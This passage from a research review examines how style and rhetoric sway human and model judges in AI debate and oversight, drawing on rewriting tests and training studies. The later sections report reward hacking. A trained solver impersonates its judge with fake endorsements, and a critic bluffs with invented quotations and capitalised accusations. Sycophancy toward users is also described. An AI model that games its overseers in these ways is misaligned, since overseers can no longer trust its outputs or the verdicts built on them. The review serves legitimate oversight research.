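| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% | 9 points |

The close match is partly luck. With as few judges as Carro's group had, the nine-point gap could easily have been zero or twenty. But the direction is consistent, and it fits both of debate's theoretical advantages. An opponent can supply missing evidence, and an equally polished opponent cancels out the speaker's style. Debate provides both at once, so we can't tell from the gap how much each contributes.

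Accuracy is much lower in the two later studies. Michael's and Khan's judges had verified quotations, but Carro's judges had none and had to decide between two confident accounts of, for example, whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed. Style can influence a verdict more when a judge can verify so little, although harder questions or stronger prior beliefs could also explain the lower figures.

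### Checking a critic or taking its word

Model judges have a more mixed record. Debate without a hidden document made some of Carro's model judges more accurate and others less. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% before the debate to 90% after it, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy in both formats, from 85% to 79% in debate and from 84% to 77% in consultancy. These judges often knew the answer already, so persuasive arguments for the wrong side could overturn more correct answers.

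In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles to look more closely at why debate helps some model judges and not others. A stronger model, the proposer, argued for its own answer, and a weaker model judged whether that answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic as strong as the proposer also agreed or disagreed with the answer. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it had not chosen, and the judge could see the whole problem.

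The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly, however often the proposer is right. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no clear difference in the other two.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct answers hardly changed. Consultancy had made them agree with the proposer more often whether or not it was right, the same response bias that Rahman's human judges showed. In training, approving a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct answer only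 withholds a reward.

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings that benefited and those that did not. In the pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. If the critic said that a program failed on a particular input, the judge worked through that input. In the other pairings, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and summarised the disagreement as if it were testimony from two witnesses.

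This distinction matters for style, although the experiment didn't vary style. A judge who works through the input learns whether the program fails, however the critic phrased the objection. Without that check, the judge has to decide whose testimony to believe, and the speakers' manner is one of the few cues available. Because there were only five pairings and the two differences appeared together, we can't say which mattered more.

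Judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first response did about as well as those who also read the rebuttals. In tasks like these, a developer could drop the later speeches, which cost money and give the speakers more chances to persuade without providing new evidence. It is unknown whether this holds for questions that a judge can't check. Khan's group kept three rounds so that debaters could criticise each other and then defend themselves.

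### Arguments that rate well but persuade less

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that in debates between language models, arguments that readers rated as clearer and better supported won fewer verdicts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if style cues work by making arguments seem better.

The study used 145 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Before the debates, the researchers asked four models for their opinions several times in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. Each model then argued both for and against its own opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

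All four models won more often when they defended their stated opinions. The researchers then had another model, GPT-5-chat, rate pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its opinion and one against. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The same pattern appeared in consultancy. The side that persuaded the judge less therefore tended to get the better ratings.

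Carro's group suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people, and that elaborate arguments look better. They acknowledge that this may not apply to language models.

A simpler explanation is that the judge's own opinions influenced its verdicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same answer to a given question in about 85% of its debate verdicts, whichever models were debating. If its opinions resembled the debaters', a debater arguing for its own opinion was usually defending one the judge already held. That debater could win even with a worse argument than its opponent's. This would also explain why verdicts diverged from quality ratings, without any special link between sincerity and persuasion.

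The result has other limitations. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments, but Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates and might have rated the arguments differently. GPT-5-chat also compared single arguments, whereas Haiku read entire debates. When the debating models took turns, Haiku favoured whichever spoke second, so its verdicts did not depend only on the quality of the arguments. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment could not measure accuracy.

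The result shows that a high rating for clarity or support is not a reliable sign that an argument will persuade. If a developer asks a model to rate the arguments in a set of debates, and winners and losers score about the same, the developer cannot conclude that presentation had no effect on the verdicts, because the judge's own opinions could have hidden the effect. GPT-5-chat did not rate expressed confidence, so confidence could have influenced the verdicts without affecting the ratings.

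## Rewriting tests on model judges

Fake citations lead model judges to choose many wrong answers, and rewriting an answer as a list or changing its length can reverse their verdicts. Confident wording seems to matter less to recent models, at least on questions they can probably answer without help. In the broadest test of rhetoric, plain explanations of wrong answers misled judges about as much as deliberately persuasive ones.

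### How a rewriting test works

In a rewriting test, a researcher changes an answer's presentation but not its correctness, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, used solutions to mathematics problems that GPT-4o had written with deliberate mistakes. Their test goes like this:

1. The judge reads a problem and a wrong solution and gives the solution a score from 0 to 5.
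2. The researchers add a sentence to the solution, such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly." They leave the mathematics alone.
3. The judge scores the new version with no memory of the old one.
4. The researchers compare the two scores. The mistake is still there, so the score should not rise.

On the MATH benchmark, such sentences raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average score from 4.20 to 4.45, an increase of 5.9%. GPT-4o's average fell from 2.92 to 2.90.

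GPT-3.5-turbo therefore scored wrong solutions above four out of five even without any attempt to persuade it. Some partial credit may be fair, but the two judges' scores differed by 1.28 points on the same solutions, about five times as much as the expert's approval added. A judge's ability to find mistakes can affect its scores far more than its susceptibility to a style cue.

Rewriting tests can use the same model to judge both versions of a debate, so differences between judges don't affect the comparison. Liu's group had to compare different groups of people because someone who has read one version cannot judge another afresh. Rewriting tests are also inexpensive enough to cover many cues at once. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated the rewriting and used it to measure 12 biases.

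### Early tests of length and quotations

In one attempt to improve their debaters, Khan and colleagues had a critic comment on a draft, which the debater then revised. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether they were any better.

GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debated 291 questions in a tournament, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters were told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and those with higher word counts tended to win more often.

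The debaters wrote new arguments at each length, and the longer ones had room for more evidence, so this was not a strict rewriting test. Khan's group nevertheless blamed verbosity bias for the result, and reported that their model judges favoured longer arguments even when their quality was lower. In later debates they asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

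In their test of quotations, adding prose helped the wrong side, and the same happened in consultancy. This test has a similar limitation, because prose can contain lies as well as style.

Quotations can also be an authority cue. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them. A debater may therefore make an invented line more convincing just by putting it in quotation marks.

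### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Hwang and colleagues tested seven kinds of persuasive sentence on 14 model judges. The table covers the four judges they discuss in most detail: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each of the four scored solutions from six benchmarks, giving 24 cases per kind of sentence. The last column averages the published percentage changes over those 24 cases.

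| Appeal | Content of the added sentence | Cases in which the score rose | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 of 24 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer made an effort and trusts the judge to reward it | 23 of 24 | +2.2% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will naturally agree | 20 of 24 | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 of 24 | +1.5% |
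| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see that the solution is sound | 16 of 24 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 of 24 | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer worked under difficult circumstances | 7 of 24 | −1.0% |

Most of these effects are small. Hwang's group reports larger averages, such as 2.5% for authority, because it averaged only the cases where the score rose. Authority is the only one of the seven that is clearly a style cue in the sense used so far. The others mostly appeal to the judge's feelings or self-image.

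Combining appeals was more effective than using one alone. On the MATH problems, the smaller Qwen model raised its scores by 1.7% for authority, 1.6% for consistency and 7.4% for the two together. A debater could discover such combinations during training, so testing one cue at a time may underestimate how much a debater can sway a judge.

The researchers also had the smaller Qwen model choose between two solutions to each of 100 problems. When they added an authority sentence to one solution, its win rate rose from 36% to 41%. The other solution's win rate fell from 41% to 40%, and ties fell from 23% to 19%. The added sentence may therefore have broken ties more often than it reversed preferences, although with 100 problems the whole shift could be chance.

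### Larger judges and counter-prompts

Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger judges are not much safer. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more cases than Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o did so in more cases than GPT-4o mini.

Counting only the cases in which a score rose ignores those in which it fell. Averaged over all seven appeals and six benchmarks, GPT-3.5-turbo's scores rose by 2.4%, the smaller Qwen model's by 1.5% and the larger one's by 1.1%, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.7%. GPT-4o marked solutions down by 4.5% on average when they claimed majority support, perhaps because it treated the claim as a sign that something was wrong. These results are some evidence that stronger models resist crude appeals better, but there were only four judges, and they differ in more than size.

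The researchers tried two counter-prompts, again with the smaller Qwen model. In one, they told the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution, which reduced the effects of consistency and pity but not those of identity and reciprocity. In the other, they asked the judge to reason step by step before scoring, which tended to make the bias worse because the judge repeated the persuasive language in its own reasoning. For example, if the judge writes that an expert approved the solution, it may then treat that approval as a reason for its score.

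Hwang's group take this as evidence that prompting cannot remove the problem, but the evidence is limited because they tested the prompts on one mid-sized model and one benchmark.

### Lists, professional tone and jargon

Hwang's appeals come from Aristotle's theory of rhetoric, but a model judge may have weaknesses that no theory of human persuasion would predict. *Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for such weaknesses in the judges' verdicts. The researchers first collected cases in which model judges disagreed with people and searched for features of the answers that could explain why. They then took cases in which they had agreed, rewrote answers to change one feature, and counted how often the model reversed its choice.

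EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that the team drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. It gives these average reversal rates:

| Feature | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o was more sensitive to lists than the average judge and reversed 39.4% of its choices. In a separate test of length, it reversed 36.6%.

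Lists had the strongest effect of the five cues, more than three times that of jargon. Researchers who tested only the cues known to impress people would have missed this effect. Lists are also easy for a debater to use, since either side can break its case into numbered points.

These rates measure departures from people's preferences, though, not from the truth. A comprehensive list may include helpful points that the original lacked, and a focus on implementation changes what an answer is about. The preprint also uses the measurements to correct verdicts, but this can only bring a judge closer to the preferences of the people in the datasets.

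### Confident wording and fake citations

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how confident wording affects model judges in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They gave each judge a correct and an incorrect answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. A language model had rewritten the incorrect answer in assertive terms, such as "It is definitively established that", and the correct one in hesitant terms, such as "It is possible that".

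A second test added made-up citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the incorrect answer and left the correct answer plain. A third added professional formatting to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers also used an existing test of length. The table shows, for each cue, how often three judges chose the correct answer when the cue favored the incorrect one.

| Judge | Confident wording | Fake authority | Length | Formatting |
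|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 71% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93% | 51% | 76% | 91% |

Confident wording misled these judges in at most 8% of cases, and some of those errors would probably have happened anyway. Fake authority caused far more errors, and Gemma 4 did no better than chance when faced with it. Yin's group don't report accuracy without any cue, but the questions in both tests came from TruthfulQA, and the judges answered at least 92% correctly when confident wording was the only misleading cue. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain most of the errors with fake authority.

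Confident wording may still have influenced the judges, despite their strong results. TruthfulQA is a well-known public benchmark, and these models could probably answer most of its questions already. In the log-odds model, a judge who would be right 99% of the time without the cue has log-odds of 4.6. A difference in tone that lowers the log-odds by 1.8, enough to take the earlier judge from 73% to 31%, would leave this one right 94% of the time. A test on questions that judges can answer alone may therefore greatly understate the effect on questions that they can't.

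*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases, including biases towards length, authority and assertive wording, and reports that even a strong judge such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet is highly susceptible to several of the 12.

### Plain explanations and persuasive ones

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that more persuasive writing did not mislead judges more, which suggests that style cues were not the main reason the judges were misled.

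Their 14 judges were models that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The researchers kept each answer the same and varied only the explanation that came with it:

- no explanation;
- a plain justification of 80 to 100 words;
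- the step-by-step reasoning that the model had written when it produced the answer;
- a persuasive rewrite of that reasoning, using one of 41 techniques such as flattery, threats, time pressure or expert endorsement.

The rewrites had to keep the original evidence and approximate length. In one example, the plain explanation ranks countries by where their lines end on a chart. A persuasive version ranks them the same way but appeals to a "shared, common-sense way of reading the graph".

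| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Adding any plausible explanation lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Persuasive explanations had no more effect than plain ones. On average, judges became more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers (the signal detection criterion c fell by about 0.4), with no clear change in their ability to tell them apart (d′ stayed roughly the same). Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points.

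The researchers then had three language models rate how much rhetoric each explanation contained, from 1 to 5. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between these ratings and the drop in the rejection rate for wrong answers was 0.00. Threats, which had the highest rating, lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points when the model writing the explanation could see the image. The technique with the lowest rating, which packs in as much information as possible, lowered it by 14.4 points. Expert endorsement lowered it by 13.9 points and endorsement by an authority lowered it by 11.8, while a plain justification lowered it by 12.7.

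As a further control, the researchers wrote an explanation made of general phrases about "key visual elements" and "subtle details" that would fit almost any image. Predictability to a language model is a common measure of fluency, and this explanation's wording was the most predictable of all, although human raters found it less readable. It made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, so smooth, official-sounding text was not enough to persuade them without reasons that fitted the question.

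### What the null result rules out

In these tests, most of the damage came from giving the judge a reason to accept the answer. This is strong evidence against the idea that model judges fall for whatever sounds most persuasive. Marcoccia's experiments found something similar in people, since short wrong answers with no special rhetoric were enough to stop them saying "I don't know".

Fake authority may have worked so well on Yin's judges partly because the wrong answer came with a citation and the correct answer had no support at all. Cai's expert endorsements replaced part of an explanation that already gave reasons, and they added almost nothing. An authority cue might therefore matter less in a debate, where both sides give reasons, than it did for Yin's judges. An experiment could test this by giving the correct answer a plain justification and the wrong one a fake citation.

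However, the null result covers only a limited range of rhetoric. The 41 techniques had average ratings from about 1.8 to 3.0 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for a plain justification. Stronger rhetoric might have had an effect. The explanations were also all of similar length, so the experiment did not test for verbosity bias.

Averaging over 14 judges could also hide weaknesses specific to one judge. The ranking of techniques by effectiveness differed widely between judges, so a technique might help with one judge and backfire with another. A debater trained against a single judge would need to exploit only that judge's weakness. But the evidence for such individual weaknesses is thin, because the ranking for the same judge also changed a lot when the researchers generated the explanations in a slightly different way. Stable weaknesses should have produced more similar rankings.

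Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted, rejecting more wrong answers with an explanation than without one, although GPT-5.6 Luna was susceptible in a later test on different images. Knowing the answer helped judges only partly. On easy questions, which judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Cai's group ran the commercial models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, but explanations also raised the ratings of wrong answers when the group asked judges to reason first.

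### Skilled advocates in legal cases

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, varied the advocate rather than a particular feature of the text. They chose 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Model judges in twenty set-ups then read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, and decided who should win.

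The advocates argued for either side at random, so each would win half the time if their skill made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A judge can be moved by a better argument without being at fault. Suttle and Lillis point out that a hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the judge's mind, and debate as an oversight method also needs a judge who responds when a debater quotes the log. They distinguish two ways one advocate can do better than another. The advocate may raise a point the judge would otherwise have missed, which can improve the decision, or may make the same points more convincingly, which gives the judge no new information.

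To separate the effects of style and content, researchers gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. When a model argued against a copy of itself, the copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings, usually by a small margin, so the judges were responding partly to content. But when both advocates had the summary, the stronger one kept most of its advantage, which may have come from style or from better legal reasoning about the same points.

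Whatever its source, a large advantage limits the judge's accuracy when a question has a correct answer. Suppose the stronger advocate has the correct side half the time and wins 90% of its debates. Even if it wins every debate on the correct side, it must also win 80% of those on the wrong side. The judge is then right in all the debates where the stronger advocate has the correct side but only 20% of the others, so its overall accuracy is at most 60%. With a win rate of 71%, the maximum is 79%. These limits don't apply when two copies of the same model debate each other, which is a further reason to match debaters closely. They also don't apply directly to the appeals, since a case that divides senior judges may have no single correct answer.

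### Judges that are hard to persuade

Low persuadability can also be a sign of poor judgment. GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, was the judge least affected by the advocates' skill, but it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skill seems to have made little difference to GPT-5-nano because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

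The contrast was sharper when judges heard only one side, as in consultancy. Suttle and Lillis first asked each judge to decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano switched in 82% of cases and one version of Qwen3 in 93%. With more reasoning allowed, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in 7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%.

But Claude's figure rose to 55% when the same argument about the same case came as a user's reply to Claude's own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users. Sycophancy could affect any oversight method that asks a model judge for an initial view and then has a consultant reply to it.

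If a judge reverses a tenth or more of its verdicts after a change in order that should make no difference, some of its reversals after a rewrite into a list or jargon will be arbitrary too. That share may be lower in *Auditing the Judge*, because its rates come from cases on which people and models had agreed, and these were probably clearer than disputed appeals. A fair test would still compare each rewrite with a neutral paraphrase.

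### Whether newer judges still favour length

Some model judges still prefer longer answers, but others do not. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judges using pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama and two Gemini models favoured the longer answer by 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12.

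The judges could also tell a concise answer from an incomplete one. When Soumik cut an answer short, all five chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Formatting had a larger effect than length, and most judges preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose.

GPT-4o's neutrality is compatible with the 36.6% of choices it reversed in *Auditing the Judge* when answers changed length, because reversals can go in either direction. A judge that switches to the longer answer in 18 cases out of 100 and to the shorter one in another 18 has reversed 36% of its choices but shown no overall preference. Such a judge would be unreliable, but it would not consistently reward a debater for writing more.

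In Yin's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b chose the correct answer about 95% of the time when the wrong answer was longer, while the smaller Gemma 4 did so 76% of the time. Developers who use a smaller or older model as the judge, as Kenton's group did, may therefore still need a word limit.

### Whether people and models fall for the same cues

People and models are persuaded by some of the same things, but their judgments differ too much for one to replace the other. In *DSArena* (2026), three recent model judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared pairs of data-analysis reports and agreed with human votes about two thirds of the time. The models gave more weight than people did to statistical justification and less to visual clarity and presentation.

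*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 60 pairs of stories, each with one story by a model that reasons before writing and one by a model that does not. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55% of the time, while a panel of model judges preferred it in 59 of the 60 pairs. Surface features, such as short sentences, predicted the models' scores better than they predicted people's preferences. Neither fiction nor data reports have a single correct answer, so these studies show differences in taste rather than in error rates.

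Expressed confidence also seems to affect people and model judges differently. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, an answer's opening phrase largely determined whether people accepted it, whereas confident wording rarely misled Yin's model judges. But the studies are hard to compare, because the people could not easily check the answers and the models probably knew them. Only some models share the human response to length that Steyvers found.

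Liu's debates suggest that some cues carry over from models to people, since the rhetoric that moved people had first worked on at least one model. Developers would find such shared weaknesses especially hard to detect. A method that starts from disagreements between people and models, as *Auditing the Judge* does, will miss a cue that misleads both.

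## Training runs that reward a judge's approval

A model trained on a judge's approval can learn to win that approval with wrong answers, but style is only part of how it does so. In experiments Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, a model learned to write fake endorsements into its solutions. The smaller models trained in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) won approval with normal-looking solutions that contained mistakes. Kenton's group reduced the problem by adding a critic, although the critic then tried to sway the judge with bluster and bold type.

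### How approval becomes a habit

In a training run, the model learns by trial and error what the judge approves of, whereas in a rewriting test researchers choose which cues to try. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that the judge scores above the average. Suppose a model writes eight wrong solutions to a problem. The judge gives seven of them 0.2 and gives 0.6 to the eighth, which happens to sound more assured. The average is 0.25, so training favours solutions like the eighth. After thousands of problems, the model could develop a habit of writing in an assured tone.

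Researchers detect this by tracking both the judge's approval and the share of correct answers. If approval rises while accuracy stalls or falls, the model is hacking the judge. This check only works on questions with known answers, so both teams used mathematics and hid the answers from the judge.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human judges who have limited time to check them.

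In the same year, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates against copies of themselves and found that the judge became more accurate. An earlier attempt at debate training had not clearly achieved this. But their debaters argued for assigned answers, so training could change how well a model argued but not which answer it gave. Kenton's group let the model choose its own answer, so they could see whether approval made it more truthful or only more persuasive.

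### A model that impersonated its judge

The model being trained (the solver) was of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It worked on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The solver initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

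In the baseline version, the judge read the solution without input from a critic. The solver's accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The judge also got steadily worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues read samples of the solutions and found that, 30% of the way through training, about 90% contained commentary in which the solver impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through, nearly all of them did. The solver also wrote in authoritative language, relied heavily on shortcuts and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

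One published example concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds new ones. There are nine letters, the eighth is done by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver answered 128 because it assumed the ninth letter always comes first after lunch. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed the ninth letter before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon.

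After its argument, the solver added several paragraphs written as if by satisfied readers. One passage read, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws," although Bob, the critic, was not part of this version. Near the end, the solver wrote, "Confident. I'm right." The judge repeated the faulty argument and approved the answer.

These imaginary reviews resemble the expert endorsements in Hwang's rewriting tests, which had little effect on GPT-4o. The solver may have found a more effective form of endorsement, or its mathematical shortcuts may have misled the judge more than the reviews did. We can't tell, because Kenton's group did not delete the commentary from wrong solutions and ask the judge again. The solution to the letters problem also contained a plausible argument, and in Cai's experiments a plausible argument misled judges without any special rhetoric.

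However, another result suggests that the solver had learned something that worked on almost any problem. When the researchers trained the model on the correct answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but the difference was smaller when they trained it on the judge's verdicts. Kenton's group suggest this is because a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A solver can claim an imaginary endorsement or use an authoritative tone on any problem.

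### What a critic added

In the debate version, the same model also played the critic, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave a peak of 77.3%, which served as an approximate upper limit. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the baseline and that limit, or 45%.

The two-point gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton's group consider it less important than the fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that works only if training stops at the right moment is of little use.

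Part of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the solver's first answer. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how soon judge hacking would have appeared with slower training. But slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, and the debate runs had gone on long enough for the solver's progress to level off.

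With a critic present, the solver's later solutions still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the baseline's other hacking behaviours disappeared. This suggests that the critic was better at discouraging made-up endorsements than at making the solver justify every step.

A simple competition between solutions did not have the same benefit. In another experiment, where the judge saw two solutions by the solver and rewarded the one it preferred, the solver hacked the judge even faster than in the baseline. This is compatible with the log-odds model, in which the effects of polish cancel out when debaters are equally polished, because two solutions by the same model are equally polished only on average. In any given pair one will be slightly more polished, and if the judge prefers that one, training rewards the polish.

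Kenton's group say that the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, but did not study those reasons. The contrast with debate still suggests that a judge needs someone to point out mistakes, not just an alternative to compare. Asking the solver to write in short numbered steps did not help either. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster.

It is less clear whether the critic also needs to be trained. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the baseline. But Kenton's group cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who picked the best of several drafts instead of training the model and found that optimising the critic added little.

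### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic earned the votes that the solver lost, so it gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias. In a post about the work, they add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

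This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model learning a style cue on its own. The critic could change its arguments as well as their length, but a word limit was enough to stabilize training.

At the highest limit, 150 words, the critic still tried other cues, including bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate. The post describes critiques in capital letters that called for a verdict against the solver because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

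Many critiques also had substance. The critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, and the judge found this convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, but these objections rarely won a majority of the votes. In one published debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim. As in Elasky's experiments, a bluff did little harm when the judge checked it.

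Instructions made little difference to what the critic learned. In one version, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and behaved the same way as a critic instructed to argue against every solution. The researchers also told some solvers to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode that instruction too, and these solvers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others.

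Kenton's group are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because a developer would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. On this view, a critic that exaggerates is acceptable as long as it makes the solver more accurate.

A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) shows how that can happen. Kenton and colleagues describe it as a similar set-up with easier problems, on which the solver was already close to its best. Wells and colleagues limited the solver's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), perhaps to leave it room to improve. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It condemned solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were flawed, and the judge increasingly rejected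 correct ones.

Accuracy can still rise when the judge has been hacked. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A correct solution then earns an average reward of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.05, so the solver still does better by being correct. However, the judge's verdicts would be of little use for telling whether a particular solution was right. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, every solution would earn the same reward and the solver could learn nothing from it.

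Kenton's group also rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was correct or not. This task was harder, and the critic improved only slowly, although another version of the same model had learned to classify solutions accurately. The model could therefore learn to recognise mistakes much more easily than to persuade the judge of them. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

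### A weaker judge

Kenton's group then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

In the baseline, the solver hacked this judge very quickly, again by impersonation. One of its comments was "The judge is convinced". In debate, the critic mostly gave up on the mathematics and bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. This easily swayed the judge, even though the judge could have compared the quotations with the solution in front of it.

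Letting the solver reply to the critique raised its accuracy nearly to the level reached in the ordinary debates with the stronger judge. A reply had not helped the stronger judge, perhaps because one critique already kept its verdicts reliable.

In its replies, the solver also used bold type and capitals, and accused the critic of misconduct. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics in this version, perhaps because the two sides' aggressive styles cancelled out. But the reply also gave the solver a chance to expose an invented quotation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

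### Ordinary mistakes

Wang used much smaller models and simpler problems. The two solvers had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After some initial practice, they correctly answered 33% and 61% of 200 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. There was no critic, and the judges read each solution and gave a yes-or-no verdict without writing any reasoning.

The table shows what happened to the smaller solver with seven different judges. Its accuracy was 33% at the start in every case.

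| Judge (billions of parameters) | Answers accepted at the start | Answers accepted after 150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 47% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 (1) | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 59% | 94% | 21% |

After training, every judge accepted more answers, but no solver became clearly more accurate. For the larger solver, the cause was rewarding the judges' approval, since its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers instead. The smaller solver did not clearly improve with either reward, so the short training may have been a bigger reason for its lack of progress.

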